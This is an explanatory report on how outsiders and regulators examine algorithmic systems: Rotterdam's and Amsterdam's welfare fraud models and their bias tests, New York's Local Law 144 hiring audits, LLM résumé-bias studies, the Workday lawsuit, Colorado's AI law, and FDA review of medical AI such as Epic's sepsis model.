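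The training data was part of the problem. About half the people in it had broken a rule, because many had been selected through anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. Only 52 were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of the same size. Yet age influenced the score more than any other input, and young people scored highest. Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

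Rotterdam went back to choosing people at random after the suspension. In 2023 it planned to train a new, simpler model only on randomly chosen cases, so that past suspicions would not carry over into new scores.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would examine new applications rather than people already on welfare, and would replace the caseworker who decides which applications go to investigators. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

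The designers avoided several of Rotterdam's choices. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use sex, nationality or age, and the designers tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

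The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose lab the city consulted, pointed out that if caseworkers had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to do the same. The city also admitted that its labels were partly subjective, since people could disagree about whether an application had deserved an investigation.

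The Amsterdam project passed every official review. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it. The city also completed a privacy assessment and a human rights assessment much like the one the EU will require of public bodies.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed the plan. City staff first presented it to the council in the autumn of 2021 and returned for two more meetings. In response to members' comments, the city reduced the number of inputs to the model and removed age. But in March 2022, before anyone had tested the model for bias on new applications, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring every applicant was "disproportionate" because only about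 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### What counts as an equal error

Amsterdam had to decide what fairness would mean before it could test for it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model that show how much depends on this choice:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
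| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The dispute over COMPAS, the American reoffending score, involved the same kind of disagreement between measures.

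The city chose to equalise the second measure, which can be called the *wrongful-flag share*. It reasoned that an unnecessary investigation is a burden, and that each group should bear the same amount of it for its size. The third measure, the *wrongful-flag rate*, answers the question an honest applicant might ask: if there is nothing wrong with my application, how likely is the model to flag me anyway? The two are related by simple multiplication:

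wrongful-flag share = wrongful-flag rate × proportion of applicants with nothing to investigate.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and the model wrongly flags 100 people in each group. The share is 10% in both, so the model passes Amsterdam's test. But if 500 people in A and 400 in B had nothing to investigate, an applicant with nothing to investigate is more likely to be wrongly flagged in B (100 out of 400, or 25%) than in A (100 out of 500, or 20%). To equalise these rates at 20%, the model would have to wrongly flag only 80 people in B, and the shares would then be 10% in A and 8% in B. The model can equalise both measures only if the same proportion of applications needs investigating in each group, or if it makes no wrongful flags.

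### The first test and the correction

In May 2022, the city's analysts examined how the model handled recent applications. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

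The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions in the same way, which is rare. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, being more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the analysts *reweighted* its training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among cases that had not deserved investigation, they did the reverse. Nationality was not one of the model's inputs, but the reweighting weakened the link in the data between deserving investigation and features that non-Western applicants tended to share, so the retrained model was less likely to learn that link.

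The correction worked on the measure the city had chosen, making the wrongful-flag shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The gap between men and women, which the city hadn't tried to correct, remained. The correction also substantially widened the gaps in how often flags were wrong, both between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and between full-time parents and other people. The city didn't notice the gap for parents because it had not tested for parenthood.

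Early in 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes unfairness harder to detect.

### The live pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

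| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, in testing | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task. It sent more applications to investigators than caseworkers had, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem. The model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, according to Lighthouse, so the city had no human decisions from the same months to compare it with.

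The rise in investigations is the easier failure to explain. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers used to flag only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that need investigating and 20% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 training cases need investigating, the model flags 300 correctly and 100 wrongly, so three in four flags are right. If only 70 of 1,000 new applications need investigating, it flags 42 correctly and 186 wrongly, so fewer than one in five flags is right. Those 228 flags are more than three times the number of applications that need investigating. The model distinguishes between the two kinds of application as well as before, but far more of the new applications don't need investigating.

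The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold above 0.56. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse found no clear cause. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones. For example, a rule that flags anyone with more than three past addresses might wrongly flag 100 out of 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, in the old data, and so pass a bias test. If rents then rose in the districts where group A lives, more of its honest members would have to move. The next year, the same rule might wrongly flag 150 people in group A and still 100 in group B.

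Chance may also have contributed to the gap. If the pilot had scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% would mean about 80 men and 98 women wrongly flagged. A fair model would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same percentage gap would arise by chance only about one time in 30. The ratio alone doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. A short pilot is poor at detecting bias, although this one was enough to show that investigations had not fallen.

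Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check project in November 2023. The team had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

There is a good case for having run the experiment. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to see whether the model would work and was not committed to making it work. When the model failed, Amsterdam stopped within months, after about 1,600 applications, whereas Rotterdam's model had picked out roughly 1,000 people a year for years. The tests also revealed a bias in the caseworkers' decisions that nobody had measured before. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about cancelling the model because it meant going back to a process the city knew was biased. Amsterdam promised a report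 on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

### An objection that no accuracy test could answer

De Koning had believed that the model would be fairer and more efficient than caseworkers, but in the pilot it was not. The results supported the Participation Council's fear that the system would discriminate, though good results would have shown that fear to be wrong.

The council had also objected to the purpose of the system. By its figure, about 970 of every 1,000 applicants are not committing fraud, and even a model that made no mistakes would have scored all of them as possible suspects. Whether finding the other 30 justifies scoring everyone depends partly on the model's error rate, but also on how much weight one gives to privacy, public money and being trusted by one's own city.

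The city replied that caseworkers already check every application for irregularities, and that more than half of the investigations they start find no wrongdoing. It was also looking for mistakes, not only fraud, so 3% understates what it hoped to find. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, lists proportionality as an advantage of the model, on the grounds that it would spare people needless investigations. This is a fair answer, but it relies on a prediction that the pilot didn't support.

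De Zwart went further, doubting that a government may judge people by what others with similar records have done. Nothing in the pilot could have changed his mind, and de Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed. Rotterdam had faced a similar demand in April 2021, when the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to halt risk profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful. They wanted officials to help recipients with their paperwork instead.

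El Aazani and colleagues take a middle position. Their committee would allow profiling under strict conditions and judge each input by what officials do after the model flags someone. A city may use more information to choose whom to visit if officials will help people correct their forms than if they will investigate them for fraud. Two models with identical error rates could therefore be judged differently. The committee accepted age as an input, although Amsterdam had removed it after talking to its Participation Council. Both choices are reasonable, and more data would not settle which is better.

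Amsterdam listened to welfare recipients about the system's inputs but not about whether to proceed. Elected city councillors had even less say, because they heard of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now presents Smart Check as an example of citizens giving "valuable input", but does not mention there that they had asked the city to stop.

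### What outsiders could check

Almost everything known about these two models' errors comes from what the cities were willing to disclose. A welfare recipient can't see who else the model flagged, and no outsider could have tested either system by submitting made-up applications.

Amsterdam released its code and several versions of the model as soon as Lighthouse asked, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote tests for city staff to run on the real records, with the city sending back only totals for each group. Through these tests, Lighthouse discovered the bias against parents, which the city had missed. Lighthouse had to trust the city to report the totals honestly. It saw no sign of tampering, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, and some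 of the new figures differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

Few cities have been as open. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, had to file formal records requests with ten municipalities to obtain their impact assessments and bias analyses. A published assessment can also go out of date without anyone correcting it. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists better selection of applications than staff and more equal treatment of most groups among its advantages.

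## Hiring tools in New York

Amsterdam could test its welfare model on real applications because it held both the model and the records. Hiring software is harder to examine because a vendor often owns the program, each employer holds its own applicants' records, and rejected applicants see neither. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain software to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

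### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

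An employer might combine a program's score with a written test and an interview. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but generally doesn't if each counts for a third. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer's weighting brings it under the law.

The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

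The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A candidate may request an alternative selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to grant it.

Each day an employer uses a tool without an audit is a separate violation. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000.

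### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

The hiring program imagined earlier, which passed 30% of men and 24% of women, has an impact ratio of 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80, for women. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city's rules include a worked example, from which these rows come:

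| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

In the same example, the ratio for women as a whole is 0.979, so a check by sex alone would have found almost nothing.

Federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York's law has no such threshold, and the department's guidance says the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

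The ratio is unstable for small groups. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 Native American women, their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, but in the city's example it would remove the only ratio below 0.8.

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, men have an 8% chance of an interview and women a 2% chance. The ratio for interviews is 0.25.

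Combining employers' data can also hide a gap. An employer may rely on an audit of several companies' records if it contributed its own, or if it is using the tool for the first time. The companies don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose a large employer uses the tool to pass 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while a small one passes 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The small employer's own ratio for women is 0.40, but it could publish the combined ratio of 47% ÷ 50%, or 0.94.

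### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. A program that rejected everyone over 50 could therefore still score 1.00 in every category.

The law also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job, or whether the people it picks do the job well. A program that chose applicants by tossing a coin would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample. A low ratio doesn't prove that a program is unfair, because the groups may have applied with different qualifications. The ratio also doesn't measure how many of the tool's decisions were wrong.

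The ratios leave out applicants whose sex or race the employer doesn't know, and the auditor isn't allowed to estimate these details from other information, such as names. The published summary must state how many people are left out. In the city's example, 250 are left out and about 2,570 are included.

The law requires an audit before each employer uses a tool, but the audit normally relies on *historical data*, meaning records from the tool's use on real applicants. It therefore usually measures the tool's past results for other people. If there is too little historical data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no standards. An employer can also limit the records to a certain period or region, though the summary should explain why.

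*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate the required tests. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list the reliability of the data, the coverage of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself among the points that need attention.

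### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would find. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice about automated tools.

These figures don't establish widespread lawbreaking. An employer without an audit may not use automated screening, may give a program's score no more weight than an interview, which usually puts the program outside the law, or may be breaking the law. An outside investigator can't tell which is true. Employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them that finding no audit isn't evidence of non-compliance. The study's title refers to this problem. The count of notices may also miss some, since an employer may lawfully notify applicants by post or email, which an investigator browsing its website wouldn't see.

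Local Law 144 requires disclosure only from employers it covers, and employers initially decide for themselves whether they are covered. An employer with poor audit results therefore has some reason to decide that its tool is exempt. A public register of the tools employers use, including those they consider exempt, would make it easier to tell why an audit is missing.

### The state's check on the city

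The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law but was poorly equipped to do so. Its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to gain that expertise. She added that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

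In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

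Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The 17 problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The Comptroller called them potential violations, and the department hasn't tested most of them in an enforcement case. The number therefore indicates how much the first review missed, not how many breaches were proven.

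The 32 companies were also an unusual group, because the city had taken them from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted audits. All of them had made some attempt to comply, so neither review of the 32 could find an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

Complaints are unlikely to expose those employers either. The department asks complainants for the tool's name and type and an explanation of the suspected violation, which applicants would struggle to provide if the employer never told them about the tool. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are obeying the law, though the department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

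The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint procedures, more technical help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

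The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, and more money. By May 2026 it had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the highest number in its history. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) lists cases against companies including delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and a used-car dealer, but does not mention Local Law 144. A council bill introduced in May, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an AI oversight office inside the department with its own complaints portal. It remains in committee.

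In August, Washington Legal Foundation's legal briefing *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as something that could follow if the department carried out the recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The department also has a new research and analytics division, which could help it look for violations itself. So far, the public evidence shows that the department has more capacity to enforce the law, but not that it has used this capacity much against hiring tools.

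### Matched résumés

Outsiders can test a language model without an employer's permission if they can query it themselves. In a matched-résumé test, researchers keep the qualifications the same but change the name to suggest a different sex or race. If the model's scores change consistently, the name caused the difference. The test can therefore separate bias from real differences between groups of applicants, which the impact ratio can't do.

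In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The researchers assigned the candidates' social identities at random. The models scored women higher than men with similar education, experience and skills, but scored Black men lower than comparable candidates. With a fixed cut-off score for hiring, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

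A gap of 1 to 3 percentage points affects 10 to 30 people in every 1,000, which matters if many employers use the same model. It could still look acceptable in a New York audit, because if the favoured group passes 30% of the time, the impact ratio is between 0.90 and 0.97. A large matched test can therefore detect a consistent bias that an employer's audit wouldn't flag, and that an employer with a few hundred applicants might not be able to distinguish from chance.

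However, the researchers chose the models, the instructions and the cut-off. A real employer may use another program, hide names from it, first reject applicants who lack a required licence, or have a recruiter read every application. The test can't show which employers use a biased model or how many people have lost an interview because of it. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

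Changing only the names also misses other causes of unequal treatment. A program might ignore names but mark down long career breaks, which could affect more women than men. An impact ratio from real applicants would include that effect. An outsider could test a whole hiring process by sending fictitious applications to an employer, at some legal risk, but would usually learn only which ones got an invitation. A rejection email doesn't show whether the software or a recruiter made the decision.

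### What a lawsuit can obtain

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells human resources software, may uncover some of the missing information. Mobley claims that Workday's screening tools discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. The age claim has advanced furthest, and New York's audits don't cover age discrimination.

Workday argued that it wasn't a proper target for the claims. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the federal court in northern California agreed Workday was not an employment agency, since it didn't recruit candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers if they had handed it their usual job of rejecting and advancing applicants. New York's law, by contrast, makes only the employer responsible for the audit.

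In May 2025 the court gave preliminary permission for people aged 40 and over to join the case as a group if they had applied through Workday and been "denied employment recommendations". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), this allows the case to proceed to *discovery*, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Workday can then ask the court to break up the group, and the judge will look more closely at whether the claims belong together.

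Workday said its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period and argued that it might have to notify hundreds of millions of potential group members, according to the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the law firms representing them.

Flanagan (2026) reports in *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself* that by July 2026 the court had ordered Workday to hand over a list of every company that uses its AI hiring tools. The *Null Compliance* investigators lacked this kind of information, which someone could use to begin to distinguish employers that don't use a tool from those that use one and publish nothing. Discovery could also produce applicants' records and the tool's recommendations, which would let an expert compare results by age.

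Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and no court has yet decided whether the company's tools discriminate. In June 2026 the court ruled on another attempt by Workday to have claims dismissed, but lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a final ruling on the merits. The latest development is a magistrate judge's discovery ruling, which CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) reported in late August. Any problem that discovery reveals will be found years after the rejections, and courts often let companies keep such material confidential. A judgment could bring compensation, but it couldn't restore the career that an applicant might have had if hired in 2022.

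Private lawsuits have also become more important because federal agencies have pulled back. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, supported Mobley earlier in the case. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using *disparate impact*. Under this legal theory, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, which are what the impact ratio measures.

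### Colorado's abandoned assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI Act called for a broader examination than New York's law. It would have required organisations that deploy high-risk systems to manage the risks, complete impact assessments and take reasonable steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It covered consequential decisions in employment, education and other areas. Employers would have assessed their own systems, as some public bodies do, whereas New York requires an independent audit but little more than selection rates. Colorado's approach left more room to consider whether a tool suited the job, but it also made it easier for employers to give self-serving answers.

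Colorado's original AI act was due to start on 30 June 2026 but will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so nobody will find out how well it would have worked. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act in April, arguing among other things that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

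Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The law concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It drops the 2024 law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An applicant may learn that a program influenced a rejection and ask a person to review it, which could correct an obvious mistake about a qualification. But a reviewer who sees one application at a time can't detect a 6-point gap between groups.

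Other states have also moved away from compulsory audits. Washington Legal Foundation explains that since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. The law therefore addresses the harm and leaves employers to decide how to look for it. Connecticut's rules, which start in October 2027, draw on New York's law but require written notices instead of bias audits. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's own bias tests when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives careful employers some reason to test, but they can choose what to measure and need not publish the results.

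## Medical AI before and after regulatory clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including many programs that read scans or predict illness, and can keep them off the market. US employers, by contrast, can buy hiring software that no public authority has examined. Proposals to license the most capable general AI models often use FDA review as their example. By early 2026 the agency had authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, twice as many as by the end of 2022, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

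### The routes to market

Nearly all AI devices reach the market through *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the law. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Lee, Kramer and colleagues point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that this route does not require a prospective study, which follows new patients instead of using old records.

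*Premarket approval* is a fuller review that the FDA reserves for the riskiest devices. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective, usually by testing the device itself in clinical trials. *De Novo classification* is for a new kind of device that carries low or moderate risk but has no predicate. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets rules for the whole category, and later products can use that device as their predicate.

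Hospitals want early warning of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. In April 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Sepsis ImmunoScore, software made by the company Prenosis to predict sepsis. The decision took almost 11 months, although the law gives the agency 120 days. The FDA's order requires makers of any such software to test it on data from a representative group of patients, separate from the training data, and to report results by hospital and demographic group. They must also check that staff interpret the output correctly, and must monitor how the software performs in real use.

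Two years later the FDA cleared a sepsis program from Bayesian Health, with ImmunoScore as its predicate. The FDA's 2026 clearance letter encloses the company's comparison of the two products, from which these rows come:

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's program |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis | Any adult in emergency or acute hospital care |
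| Inputs | Up to 22 | 115 |
| Timing | One prediction | A new prediction within an hour of new data |
| Output | A risk score and one of four risk categories | A "Sepsis Risk High" flag |

Bayesian Health's program has the same purpose as the older product but many more chances to be wrong. Suppose a program raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks and checks each patient 50 times during a stay. If the checks were independent, about 5% of patients without sepsis would set off a false alarm, compared with 0.1% if the program checked each patient once. Similarity to an older product doesn't show whether that rate is acceptable. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy the FDA by citing older devices that had no AI. The category's testing rules offer some protection because they apply to every later product.

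### Updates and exemptions

Companies often retrain AI after they start selling it. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a maker describe future changes, and how it will test them, in its original application. The maker of a program that detects sepsis might propose to retrain it on newer records every six months and release each version only if it catches at least as many cases as the last one. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the maker can then make each covered change without a new application, whichever route the product took to market. The FDA approves the plan for testing new versions, but it doesn't have to review each version before it is used on patients.

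Some software needs no review. A 2016 law excludes programs that support clinical decisions if they meet four criteria, which the law firm Covington lists in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The program must not analyse medical images or signals from a device, must work with medical information, must advise a health professional, and must allow that professional to check the basis for its advice independently. A program that lists treatment options for a patient's symptoms and history, and shows the guidelines behind them, can qualify, but one that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) can't, because it analyses medical images.

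In January 2026 the FDA eased its enforcement slightly, without changing its interpretation of the law. It no longer plans to enforce the device rules against a program that offers a single recommendation, such as a specific approved drug, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The agency still reviews tools for urgent decisions because, it says, a doctor in a hurry can't check the reasoning. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't discuss AI directly, although the agency had announced it as being about AI.

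Other rules were unfinished in late 2026. The FDA's main guidance on applications for AI devices, and on managing the devices after clearance, had been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finish it in the fiscal year that began in October, and to draft advice on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August the FDA (2026) had asked the public how it should evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. It received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

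### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a program that used those records to score patients' risk of sepsis. The program had not gone through FDA clearance, but hundreds of hospitals adopted it. When ImmunoScore became the first sepsis tool the FDA had authorised, MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using others without the agency's review. The history of Epic's program is therefore evidence about medical AI that skips agency review.

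Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the program on their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (about 7%), and the program missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had often begun treatment without the program's help, and only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

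Epic had reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, whereas the outside team found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

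Much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that the program also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor had already recognised the illness. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study's findings.

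An agency could have raised the same objection from documents alone, by asking how Epic had labelled its cases. The FDA's rules for sepsis software now require makers to justify clinically how they label cases. Doctors and nurses using the program could not easily notice the problem, because a false alarm was a nuisance to them and a missed case looked like the ordinary difficulty of diagnosing sepsis. Someone had to compare thousands of alerts with patients' outcomes, and that comparison was published about three years after the program's release.

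Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the first version at every site. But when they set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. One national clearance can't show how such a program will perform at every hospital, which is a good reason to test it locally as well.

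By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study, even though the FDA had stated in 2022 that it should regulate software producing this kind of risk score as a device.

### Recalls of cleared devices

Some faults in medical AI devices are found after clearance. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared with the agency's recall records up to November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

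Some early clustering of recalls is inevitable when many devices are new, because a device cleared ten months ago can't have a recall in its third year. But the study also estimated the time to first recall, allowing for devices' different ages. About 3.4% had a recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two. Recalls therefore do cluster early, which suggests that many of the faults were there at launch.

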